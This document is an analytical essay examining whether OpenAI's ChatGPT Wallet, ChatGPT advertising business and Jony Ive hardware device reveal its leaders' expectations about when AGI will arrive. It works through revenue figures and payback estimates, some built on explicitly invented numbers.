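Three days later OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet works through "dots", personal agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 for tasks like scheduling appointments and organising travel across apps and websites.

The user adds a card once. When a dot reaches a shop's checkout, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, expiry date and security code, so neither the dot nor the shop sees the real card. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). This record would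 help settle disputes over whether the user or the agent made a mistake.

OpenAI opened the wallet only to American adults on its Pro plan, and it takes no cut of their purchases for now. It expects people to later let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time period, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). When Visa announced its partnership with OpenAI in June, Visa executive Jack Forestell imagined an agent asking, after a user had approved a thousand purchases, "Do you want me to just not check?" The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, which quotes him, reports that the companies had not settled who would bear the loss when an agent bought the wrong thing.

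Amazon stops AI agents from buying on its site and wants shoppers to use its own agent, Alexa. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that United Airlines announced a ban on agents two days before the wallet's launch, and that Delta has one as well. Other shops may block agents by accident, or their fraud systems may reject genuine orders. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's product work on monetization and payments, said it would take time for the industry to build what agents need.

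### Would shopping income still matter after AGI?

The critics' argument assumes that AGI would make ordinary consumer revenue unimportant to a lab. Altman rejected the idea behind this assumption, that AGI would bring an abrupt change, in his October 2025 interview with a16z. When Torenberg asked whether people should expect less of AGI after GPT-5, which had disappointed some of them, Altman predicted that AGI would "go whooshing by" and that the change would be more continuous than OpenAI had once thought.

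He had used the same phrase earlier in the conversation about the Turing test, which in its popular form asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. He said people had treated it as the great test of AI for decades, but when AI passed it, the world "freaked out" for a week or two and then carried on. If AGI arrives in the same way, people will still need shoes and groceries the year after, so a lab could expect AGI within two years and still want a share of what they spend.

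Whether a lab expects shopping income to matter in five years can depend heavily on whether it thinks AGI would make that income irrelevant, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two labs both think that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 30% chance of arriving in any given year, which implies about a 66% chance within three years. The first lab thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI, once it exists, will make shopping income irrelevant, and the second thinks there is a 90% chance. Income due in year five then has a 92% chance of still mattering by the first lab's estimates and a 25% chance by the second's.

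A third lab might agree with the second about what AGI would do but give it only a 5% chance of arriving each year, which would make its figure for year five 80%. The first lab would therefore have more reason to build a shopping business than the third, even though it expects AGI far sooner. An outsider who sees a lab investing in shopping can't tell whether it resembles the first or the third.

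Altman's remark doesn't settle even what he himself believes. In the same interview, Horowitz asked him how far OpenAI's spending on infrastructure could grow, and Altman said the limit was some amount of the world's GDP. He mentioned the share that is knowledge work, and added that OpenAI didn't "do robots yet". Someone who thinks in those terms expects AI to earn far more than retail commissions would. If AI did $1 trillion of work a year and a lab kept a tenth of that, the lab would earn $100 billion. To earn the same from a 4% fee, it would have to handle $2.5 trillion of shopping.

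The premise is stronger still for people who think AGI would transform the economy within a few years, by automating most paid work and speeding up science. They need only suppose that a lab with such a system would have much better uses for its staff than negotiating with retailers, even if people kept buying things. Altman had predicted a change on roughly this scale in his 2021 essay. By 2025 he also had reasons to play down such a change, because he was asking the public to get used to AI and selling it to hundreds of millions of people.

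The reply that commerce continues after AGI is incomplete, because OpenAI might not get a share of it. Sellers pay a fee to reach customers they can't reach for less. If several companies offer agents that shop equally well, sellers can favour the one that charges least, and in January 2026 two of OpenAI's biggest competitors were already charging nothing. To keep a share, OpenAI would need to give people a reason to stay with its agent, such as saved cards, a record of what they like, or habit. This could lead a lab with short timelines to hurry, so that people formed habits before capable agents became common. But any company that saw a new market opening would have the same reason to hurry, so hurrying would be weak evidence of when OpenAI expects AGI.

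The bans by Amazon and the airlines give Altman's view some support. Amazon bans agents for reasons other than their ability, so a smarter agent would face the same ban. If much of the economy responds like this, AGI could exist for years before it changes how most people shop. But a ban becomes expensive once enough customers use agents, and sellers might drop theirs quickly when they start losing orders.

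### Is a shopping agent a diversion from AGI research?

Unlike the wallet, Instant Checkout needed hardly any of the skills that make an agent useful. The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* called OpenAI's talk of "agentic commerce" premature, because a person still chose the product and clicked the button. With the protocol, ChatGPT didn't have to navigate an unfamiliar website, which is the hard part, so OpenAI could learn little from the feature about building better agents.

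A dot has to do the hard parts of shopping itself, such as understanding a vague request, comparing products across several sites and noticing when a shop has added an unwanted warranty to the basket. The same abilities would help an agent book a hospital appointment or order parts for a laboratory. Shopping also tends to give a clear result, since an order either goes through or fails, and a return suggests that the agent chose badly. A lab could use these results to train agents if its users allowed it.

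Payments have uses beyond shopping. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the wallet as a way for dots and for agents in its workplace and coding products to pay, although only dots had it at launch. In June, Visa and OpenAI said their system might eventually let coding agents buy compute and other developer services, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). An agent that runs experiments for a research team would benefit from being able to rent its own chips. This makes the wallet easier to defend than Instant Checkout as part of building capable agents.

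Three facts would help show whether that defence is true. The first is whether OpenAI moved researchers from its main models to payments or hired specialists. Its partners do at least some of the specialised work, since the card networks issue the tokens and four fraud-prevention firms are working with OpenAI. That suggests the burden on its researchers is fairly small, but OpenAI doesn't publish the size or background of the payments team.

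How OpenAI trains its models for shopping is more revealing. If dots get better at shopping whenever OpenAI releases a better general model, then shopping is mostly a use of work the company would have done anyway. If OpenAI has to train models specially for shopping, it matters whether that training also improves them at other tasks. Training that only taught a model to rank products would divert resources from more general work, though perhaps not many.

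A shopping agent that spends twenty minutes visiting websites uses much more compute than a chatbot answering one question, and OpenAI currently earns nothing from the purchase. The extra compute is probably trivial for a small group of subscribers. If OpenAI offered the agent free to all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would need many chips that its researchers could otherwise use.

### What a short trial can reveal

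OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in late September 2025 and was phasing it out by late March 2026. The feature supposedly showed what the company expected of the next decade, yet it lasted only about six months. But it was inexpensive to try and easy to end, because OpenAI had bought no goods, built no warehouses, and left most of the work of selling to its partners.

A company runs a trial like this to find out whether a business is viable. That is worth knowing if AGI is fifteen years away, and also if AGI is two years away and the trial takes six months. The launch is therefore about as likely under either timeline, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same is true of the closure, which happened because people weren't buying enough.

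OpenAI has been just as cautious with the wallet so far. According to Inquisitr, Luke Gebb, American Express's head of innovation, told CNBC that the companies had deliberately started "in a contained environment" and that OpenAI could "turn up the volume" when it chose. OpenAI can still withdraw the wallet without losing much.

OpenAI's persistence is somewhat better evidence than either product alone. Within eight months of dropping Instant Checkout, it had signed up three card networks and launched a wallet. Its leaders evidently expect people to buy things through ChatGPT for long enough to make that worthwhile. The wallet earns no commission yet, and Nayak expects the groundwork to take time, so any income from fees is further off than it was with Instant Checkout. A lab that thought shopping income would be worthless in three years would have less reason to wait for it. However, the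 wallet can earn money straight away if it makes a Pro subscription more attractive, and OpenAI loses little by waiting for the fees.

A commitment that OpenAI could not easily reverse would be stronger evidence that it does not expect AGI soon. For example, OpenAI might guarantee a retailer a minimum income for ten years, buy a payments company, or promise merchants low fees until the 2030s in return for exclusive access to their stock. Each of these would take so long to pay off that it would be hard to reconcile with expecting AGI to make retail irrelevant within three years.

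## Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman once said that he would rather take a commission on shopping than sell ads. OpenAI gave up its checkout commission within six months, but the ads it began testing in February 2026 were earning about $2 billion a year by November. OpenAI has published more figures about ads than about its other consumer products, so ads are the best test of the counterargument that such products pay for compute.

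### From "last resort" to launch

In 2024 Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI's business model. That year he also called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, and said he hated the idea as "an aesthetic choice."

Altman had softened a little by March 2025, when Ben Thompson interviewed him for Stratechery, Thompson's technology business newsletter. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Thompson argued that a company serving billions of consumers has to sell ads. He said that most people won't pay for productivity software but advertisers will pay to reach them, and that people tell ChatGPT so much about what they want that even crude ads would reach the right audience.

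Asked whether he disagreed, Altman said, "I hope not." He wasn't opposed to ads in principle, but OpenAI had a good subscription business, and he was more excited about charging a lot for an automated software engineer than about "making some number of dimes" from ads. He said he would rather try a 2% fee on things people bought after researching them in ChatGPT, and Thompson told him he was already late.

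By October 2025 Altman was "open to" advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI then put ads behind other work when it issued an internal "code red" on 2 December that directed all company resources toward improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026). It announced the ads on 16 January 2026 and showed the first ones in the United States on 9 February.

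OpenAI's accounts suggest that Altman changed his mind about advertising because the company needed money. Its revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, which beat its own target, but it spent $34 billion, as Stan reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Late in 2025, Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion for computing infrastructure over eight years. Its bills were growing faster than its income, which could happen to a lab with any timeline. A critic could instead read the change of mind as a loss of faith, because the automated engineer had not arrived. But if OpenAI's leaders had stopped expecting much from AI, they would probably have cut their infrastructure plans.

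### Who sees ads and what OpenAI promises

OpenAI shows ads to logged-in adults who use ChatGPT for free or subscribe to Go, its cheapest paid plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States. Its more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI kept the same rule when it extended ads to Europe in August, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

At launch, labelled ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had responded to before. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a grocery delivery service. Advertisers learned how many people saw or clicked an ad, but not who they were or what they had written. OpenAI showed no ads to users it believed were under 18, or alongside discussion of health, mental health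 or politics. Users could turn off personalisation, and those on the free plan could remove ads by accepting fewer messages a day.

Simo, who once ran the Facebook app, set out OpenAI's advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The main one is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also promised never to sell users' data to advertisers, not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT, and to put trust ahead of revenue.

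These promises leave OpenAI plenty of room to expand its advertising. The journalist John Battelle pointed out in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) that the company had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. It has since done both. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad talk to an AI agent that the advertiser has paid for, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. In October it introduced visual ads in image generation. *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that automated guardrails check whether a conversation is too emotionally vulnerable for one of these ads. None of this breaks the promise about answers, though a user chatting with a sponsored agent is getting answers from an advertiser.

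### How much the ads earn

OpenAI usually reports ad income as an annualized run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated 31 August, put the rate at $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch. On 3 December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that ads had reached $2 billion less than a month before Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on 30 November, and $3 billion on the day itself.

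Friar warned that she was "taking a one-day" figure and that it would take a while for $3 billion to become a steady rate, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. A rate of $3 billion a year is about $8.2 million a day, so her figure means that OpenAI sold roughly that much advertising on one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Multiplying sales from such a day by 365 is likely to overstate a full year's sales.

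The $3 billion annualized run rate for ChatGPT ads is nearly 9% of the roughly $35 billion of revenue OpenAI has projected for 2026. However, the run rate is based on one exceptional day, while the projection covers the full year, including the weeks before ads existed. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) also warns that the two are not equivalent.

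One fairer comparison is between the ad run rate and the run rate for the whole company. The company's run rate was about $50 billion in October, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, and about the same at the end of November. At the $2 billion rate from before the holidays, ads made up about 4% of revenue.

The other way is to estimate what ads will earn in 2026. If the run rate rose steadily from zero on 9 February to $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion in early November, and stays between $2 billion and $3 billion until the new year, ads will earn about $0.9 billion. That is less than 3% of the year's projected revenue and well under half of the $2.4 billion that OpenAI had forecast for ads.

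The growth is still impressive, but OpenAI had to lower its prices to get it. The price of showing an ad a thousand times fell from $60 to $25 within weeks, as Stan reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (2026). Shortly before the August milestone, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that the ads were not working well, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI responded with examples such as an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads.

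Much of the later growth came from small advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. Dividing the run rates by those numbers gives average annual spending of about $50,000 per advertiser in August and less than $20,000 in October.

### Could ads pay for compute?

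Altman hoped that Sora would help pay for compute, but it did not. The same justification is more plausible for ads, because they do make money. Critics also tend to overlook that if money limits how much compute a lab can buy, a lab with short timelines should want income more urgently than one with long timelines.

Suppose a lab expects AGI in 2028. Money it earns in 2026 can rent chips that help it get there, or get there before a rival, but money it earns in 2031 comes too late. A lab that expects AGI in 2041 can use money from either year, so it can keep its product free of ads while it gains users and start charging later. On this reasoning, starting ads early fits a short timeline at least as well as a long one.

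Even a modest ad business can pay for a lot of chips. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, $2 billion in ad revenue would rent about 76,000 GPUs around the clock for a year. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000. Some of the revenue would go toward the costs of the ad business, but the profit could still fund a good deal of research.

The reply looks weaker given the rest of OpenAI's finances. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Adding the 2026 burn to that year's projected revenue gives total cash spending of very roughly $80 billion. The estimated $0.9 billion from ads would cover about four days of that spending.

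OpenAI has changed its plans for compute spending several times. In February 2026 it told investors it was aiming to spend about $600 billion by 2030. By July it had raised the figure to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). In a presentation that month, the company put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, as Stan reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The $856 billion may include items that the other figures leave out. It averages about $171 billion a year, though OpenAI will spend less in the early years and more in the later ones.

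Contracts are harder to change than plans, and in November AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730 billion of contracts that OpenAI had signed for compute, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The total includes some contracts at their maximum value, and most have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have to pay if it cancelled.

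The table shows how long ads would take to bring in each of these sums at a constant $2 billion a year.

| Sum | Amount | Time for ads to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cash burn in 2026 | $45 billion | 22½ years |
| Investment announced in February 2026 | $110 billion | 55 years |
| Signed compute contracts, November 2026 | $730 billion | 365 years |
| Planned compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | $856 billion | 428 years |
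| Commitments Altman cited in late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | 700 years |

These times don't account for the growth in ad income, which doubled in about two months. If it reached the $102 billion that OpenAI has forecast for 2030, it would be nearly a third of the $350 billion of total revenue in the July presentation. But a lab that expects AGI by 2029 can't count on money from 2030 to help it get there, and ads are a small source of funds in the years that matter most to it.

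Investors provide much more money than ads do. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank eighteen days after the first ads appeared. Ads may help persuade investors, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked them to a planned stock market listing, but that is a different argument from saying that ads pay for chips.

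OpenAI is also probably not short of cash now. According to a TechCrunch article reprinted by Ammon News, it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. About $90 billion would remain after the expected burn for 2027. The July presentation projected a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, which leaves roughly $193 billion for 2028 to 2030. If OpenAI burned that amount evenly and raised no more money, it would run out in the first half of 2029. Ad revenue would therefore matter most to the company's solvency around the time when a lab with short timelines would expect to have AGI already.

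OpenAI's leaders didn't know all this when they approved the ads. They had not yet announced the $110 billion, and internal projections showed large losses. A company in that position might reasonably have wanted a second source of income in case investors lost interest, even if it expected AGI within three years. The ad business is so far too small to explain much of how OpenAI pays for compute, but that doesn't show that its leaders were wrong to try ads, or that they expected AGI to be far off when they did.

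### The consumer company OpenAI didn't plan

A small return can justify a project that costs little, and OpenAI already had an audience, the most expensive part of an advertising business. Altman told Stratechery that the founders had planned to publish research papers, with no product in mind and no idea how they would make money. He said he had wanted "to get to run an AGI research lab" and hadn't expected to run a big consumer internet company.

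ChatGPT was a side project by comparison. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and had planned to build a chatbot on it. Altman and a few others thought that releasing such a strong model and the chat format together would be too much of a shock, so they proposed releasing the chatbot first with the older GPT-3.5. Most of their colleagues didn't think it would be very good. After the launch, a surge of users broke the servers each day, and each peak was higher than the last. By the fifth day, Altman recognised the pattern from start-ups he had advised. He went home and told his partner that it was "really bad".

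By August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI therefore already had an audience for ads, and people were already saying in their chats what they wanted to buy. It began testing ads 24 days after announcing the plan. Google first took in more than $1 billion in a year in 2003, three years after launching AdWords. The comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because Google's figure is a full year's revenue and the advertising market was much smaller then, but it gives some idea of how much an existing audience helps.

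Most people who sell ads, like the developers of a checkout page, would not otherwise be training models. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reports that advertising "seemed like an afterthought" at OpenAI at times in 2026.

Accident only partly explains OpenAI's consumer business, because by March 2025 Altman had embraced it. He told Thompson that within five years he wanted a handful of products with billions of users each, and that he expected new kinds of devices and web browsers. When Thompson asked whether a website with a billion daily users or the best AI model would be more valuable in five years, Altman chose the website.

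He compared AGI to the transistor, the tiny switch used in all modern electronics. He expected AGI to be cheap and spread into everything, so having it would not by itself set a company apart. He thought only the very best models would keep an advantage, and much of the value would go to companies with popular products or the cheapest computing.

These remarks are better evidence of Altman's expectations than the ads are. He made them ten months before OpenAI announced ads, when he was still saying that he disliked ads, so he was not justifying a decision already made. They suggest that he rejected the premise that AGI would make consumer revenue unimportant. If he did, one answer to Hassabis's question is that Altman thought a large audience would still be worth having after AGI, which implies no doubt about when AGI will arrive.

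A critic can fairly suspect that Altman was flattering his own company, which at that time had a very popular chatbot and competitors with models nearly as good. But that suspicion is a reason to discount everything he says about the future, including the forecasts of imminent AGI that critics want to compare with his behaviour.

### Ads and free access

Friar gave a different defence in Davos on 21 January 2026, the same week that Hassabis raised his doubts. She said that OpenAI wanted AGI to help everyone, not just to be "for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). She argued that the company needed a strong business model to bring AI to the wider population. Simo had made much the same case in her announcement, where she said that access to AI would affect whether it widened opportunity or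 reinforced existing divides.

This argument becomes more urgent if OpenAI's leaders expect AGI soon. Within a few years, people who can't afford a subscription would miss out on something far more valuable than today's chatbot. A lab that took its mission seriously might then accept ads it found distasteful.

The argument better explains why ChatGPT should be free than why it needs ads. OpenAI offered a free version without ads for more than three years, using money from subscribers and investors. Ads don't yet add much to that money. At $2 billion a year, they bring in less than $2 per weekly user, or about 15 cents a month, so Altman's "dimes" was about right. One $8-a-month Go subscriber brings in as much as the ads do from roughly fifty users.

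Go fits the argument badly because its subscribers pay and still see ads. OpenAI could answer that ads keep the price of Go down, and $8 is a lot of money in many countries. But advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend, and OpenAI began by showing ads to Americans, as a company looking for revenue would be expected to do. It could still use ad income from rich countries to support free users in poor ones. If so, it should raise the limits on free use as that income grows.

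OpenAI probably wanted ads to support free access as well as to make money. The free-access motive is almost no evidence of when OpenAI expects AGI, because a lab that expected it in fifteen years could make the same argument for free access to the AI it already has.

### What an ad business does to a company

Critics have a good reply to the claim that ads take little effort. A serious advertising business takes years to build and changes the company's priorities, even though showing a sponsored link under an answer is easy. If OpenAI's leaders expected AGI by 2028, they would have little reason to start building one.

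Battelle expected the first ads to be a crude prototype that would grow over the next few years into a platform that "will probably make Instagram look tame." He noted that Google and Facebook had started in nearly the same way. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (Battelle, 2026), he took OpenAI's celebration of its first $1 billion as a sign that it hoped to repeat Google's rise.

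OpenAI has quickly added the usual parts of an advertising platform. In May it introduced a tool for businesses to buy ads themselves and let them pay per click rather than per view, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. By August it had more than 50 technology and measurement partners, and software advertisers can use to check whether someone who saw an ad later bought the product. Over the following months it hired advertising staff from Meta.

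Some of the work on ads needs AI specialists as well as salespeople. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several messages, and a system that runs auctions among advertisers. Someone had to train that model, and running it takes compute. It is therefore no longer safe to claim that ads take nothing from research, though they may take little. OpenAI hasn't published how many researchers or chips it uses for this work.

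The change in how advertisers pay could shift OpenAI's aims without anyone breaking a promise. When advertisers pay for views, OpenAI earns more if people use ChatGPT more. Most campaigns now pay for clicks or purchases instead, so OpenAI earns more if people come to ChatGPT to shop. It could keep every answer honest and still begin to favour features that lead to conversations about holidays and mattresses over features that help with mathematics. Managers responsible for billions of dollars in ad revenue would also strongly influence how the company divides its staff and chips.

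The risk that advertising will corrupt a company is real, but it doesn't clearly support the critics' conclusion about timelines. If the corruption takes five or ten years, a lab that expects AGI in two has less reason to worry about it, just as it has less reason to value profits that take that long. The critics' argument works better against a lab that expects AGI soon and also cares what kind of company it will be when AGI arrives. OpenAI claims to be such a lab, so the critics can fairly ask why it would take on incentives it once found unsettling just before the moment it considers most important.

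The revenue figures also count against part of the rejoinder. OpenAI earned money from ads before it had a mature ad platform, which may take years to build.

### How soon ads pay for themselves

OpenAI has not published what it spends on its advertising business, so any estimate of the payback time has to assume a cost. This one assumes $500 million a year since January 2026, enough for 1,000 people at $500,000 each, including their equipment and the compute for choosing ads. If income rose steadily between the reported run rates, total income would have exceeded total spending around the end of September, less than eight months after launch.

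If ads instead cost $1 billion a year, OpenAI would finish 2026 about $0.1 billion behind, having earned about $0.9 billion. But at the run rate from before the holidays, it would be earning twice what it spent, so it would make up the difference by about February 2027. Payback would depend on years of further growth only if ads cost close to $2 billion a year.

Under either of the first two assumptions, ads resemble the quick project in the earlier example, which was worth starting even if AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving each year. A lab with a billion users would have good reason to launch ads whether its timelines were short or long, so the launch has a likelihood ratio only a little above 1.

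OpenAI's advertising push since the summer is slightly better evidence for the critics, because the company is now hiring, cutting ad prices and building tools for a larger business. It might be giving up revenue now to win a market that will produce income in 2030, but it might also need the money sooner. OpenAI's total annualized revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, and its revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Lower prices can raise income immediately if they attract enough new advertisers, and ad income did double that autumn.

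The limits OpenAI has put on ads may be more revealing. A lab that expected ad income to be worthless in three years would want as much of it as possible now. It might show ads to all its subscribers and put them beside questions about health, where drug companies and insurers would pay well. OpenAI has done neither, giving up money today partly to protect the trust that later income depends on. A company that expects to need its customers for a long time would behave this way. But this is weak evidence of a long timeline, because users can switch to another chatbot in minutes and regulators can act within months, so a lab that expected AGI soon would have to be careful too.

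## Hardware devices at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI gave up its checkout within six months and could stop showing ads at any time, but a physical device takes years to design and manufacture, and its maker has to spend a lot before selling any. OpenAI began working toward one in 2023, and it was still not on sale in early December 2026.

### The purchase of io

The project started as a collaboration with Jony Ive, who had led the design of the iPhone at Apple. Altman and Ive (2025) write in *A letter from Sam & Jony* that the work outgrew its informal beginnings, and in 2024 Ive founded the company io with three other Apple veterans. OpenAI acquired 23% of io late that year, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Teams With iPhone Designer Jony Ive in $6.5 Billion Deal*. On 21 May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying the rest, and by 9 July the io team had joined OpenAI.

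The commonly quoted $6.5 billion is the value the deal put on all of io. OpenAI paid $5 billion in its own shares for the 77% it didn't already own, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI is buying iPhone designer Jony Ive's AI devices startup*. Those figures imply a total of $6.49 billion, which fits the "just under $6.5 billion" reported by Michigan Public (2025) slightly better than NBC DFW's own $6.4 billion. The deal was OpenAI's largest acquisition up to then. Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so the shares it paid were worth about a sixtieth of the company.

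Altman and Ive revealed little about what they were making. In their letter, they complained that people still used AI through "traditional products and interfaces", and they didn't mention AGI. In a video, Altman spoke of a "family of devices". MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), citing The Information, lists a speaker, a lamp and possibly glasses.

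The firmest information about dates comes from a lawsuit that iyO, an audio start-up, brought against OpenAI over the name "io". In February 2026 OpenAI told the court that it had dropped the name and would not ship a device before the end of February 2027, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops ‘io’ Branding for Planned AI Hardware*. It had earlier planned to unveil the device in the second half of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027* adds that OpenAI had no packaging or marketing materials yet. OpenAI had a reason to stress the delay, because it was asking the judge to postpone a hearing until January 2027, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026) reports. But the date it gave was only the earliest possible one, and nothing since suggests that OpenAI will ship sooner.

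On 6 December 2026 Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that the device would come out in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026). He described a doughnut-shaped device about the size of a hockey puck, which people would use to talk to their dots, the same personal agents that can shop with ChatGPT Wallet. In *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, Constantin (2026) recounts earlier Bloomberg reports of a screenless speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own. Telecompaper's *OpenAI prepares 'donut' size AI speaker for launch in 2027* gives an expected price of over $300.

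### Why hardware is a stronger test

OpenAI could add a checkout to ChatGPT using software and sellers that already existed. Selling a speaker requires a finished design, tooling (the moulds and machinery to make it), contracts for parts and assembly, and a way to handle repairs and returns. Ma, Tilley and colleagues reported in *OpenAI Raids Apple for Hardware Talent, Manufacturing Partners* that OpenAI was hiring people who had worked on Apple's devices and turning to Apple's suppliers. Tang Tan, one of io's founders, became chief hardware officer and reports directly to Altman, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI reportedly poaching Apple talent to build first consumer device*.

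OpenAI seems to have changed its manufacturing plans at least once. TechNode's *OpenAI teams up with Luxshare and Goertek to develop new AI device* (2025) named the Chinese company Luxshare as the assembler. TrendForce later relayed a report that OpenAI had moved the order to Foxconn to avoid having the device made in China, and that Foxconn would build it in the United States or Vietnam.

OpenAI's leaders must have known when they bought io that income from it was a long way off. Soon after the announcement, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo predicted that mass production would begin in 2027, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam may assemble OpenAI and Jony Ive's AI device*. Even if OpenAI hoped to start selling devices at the end of 2026, that was about eighteen months away, half of the three years that count as a short AGI timeline.

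The device is weaker evidence than Sora in one respect, because it probably diverts fewer resources from AGI research. Its designers are mostly hardware specialists, and it uses hardly any of OpenAI's chips until someone talks to it. The case against short timelines therefore depends mostly on how long the device will take to earn income.

### When could the device pay for itself?

TechNode reported OpenAI's target of 100 million devices, but not how long OpenAI expected that to take. Apple took nearly four years to sell its first 100 million iPhones. The sales figures in the table are invented and reach 100 million in a little under five years. The table assumes a profit of $100 per device, about a third of the reported price, and counts only the $5 billion in shares as the cost.

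| Year ending | Devices sold | Profit on sales | Balance since the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | none | none | −$5.0 billion |
| May 2027 | very few | almost none | −$5.0 billion |
| May 2028 | 5 million | $0.5 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| May 2029 | 15 million | $1.5 billion | −$3.0 billion |
| May 2030 | 25 million | $2.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| May 2031 | 35 million | $3.5 billion | +$3.0 billion |
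| May 2032 | 40 million | $4.0 billion | +$7.0 billion |

On these assumptions, OpenAI recovers its money in mid-2030, five years after the purchase. In the earlier payback model, *h* is the yearly chance that AGI makes the income irrelevant. Buying io has an expected gain of about $4.0 billion if *h* is 5%, and an expected loss of $1.6 billion if *h* is 20%. The purchase stops being worthwhile once *h* passes about 14%, which is equivalent to a 50% chance of AGI within four and a half years.

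The result depends heavily on the profit per device. If each new owner also bought a year of ChatGPT Go at $8 a month, OpenAI would earn nearly twice as much per device. Doubling the profit would make the purchase worthwhile up to an *h* of about 25%, which means even odds within two and a half years. But the table leaves out salaries, tooling and marketing, and it assumes that the device succeeds. Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic (2025) warned in *OpenAI’s hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive* that it could fail, as had the much-publicised AI badge from Humane, another company founded by former Apple staff. A 50% chance of failure would cancel out the doubled profit.

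The calculation applies to OpenAI's 2025 decision to buy io. When OpenAI's leaders kept the device during the cuts of March 2026, they had already spent the $5 billion. If finishing the device would have taken another $1 billion, continuing had an expected gain of more than $3 billion even at an *h* of 20%. Keeping the device is therefore much weaker evidence of long timelines than buying io was.

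### Is the device a hedge?

OpenAI's leaders could have bought io as insurance against AGI arriving late, knowing that they would lose money on it if AGI arrived soon.

The numbers in the table can be used to estimate roughly how unsure OpenAI's leaders would have to be about when AGI will arrive. Suppose AGI arrives either before the device ships, making the device worthless, or after May 2032, by which time the device has earned $12 billion. The $5 billion purchase then breaks even if the chance of late AGI is 5/12, or about 42%. If the leaders valued a dollar twice as much in the world where AGI is late, because they would need it more, the purchase would break even at a 21% chance. If they thought the chance was only 5%, they would have to value a dollar in that world more than eight times as much.

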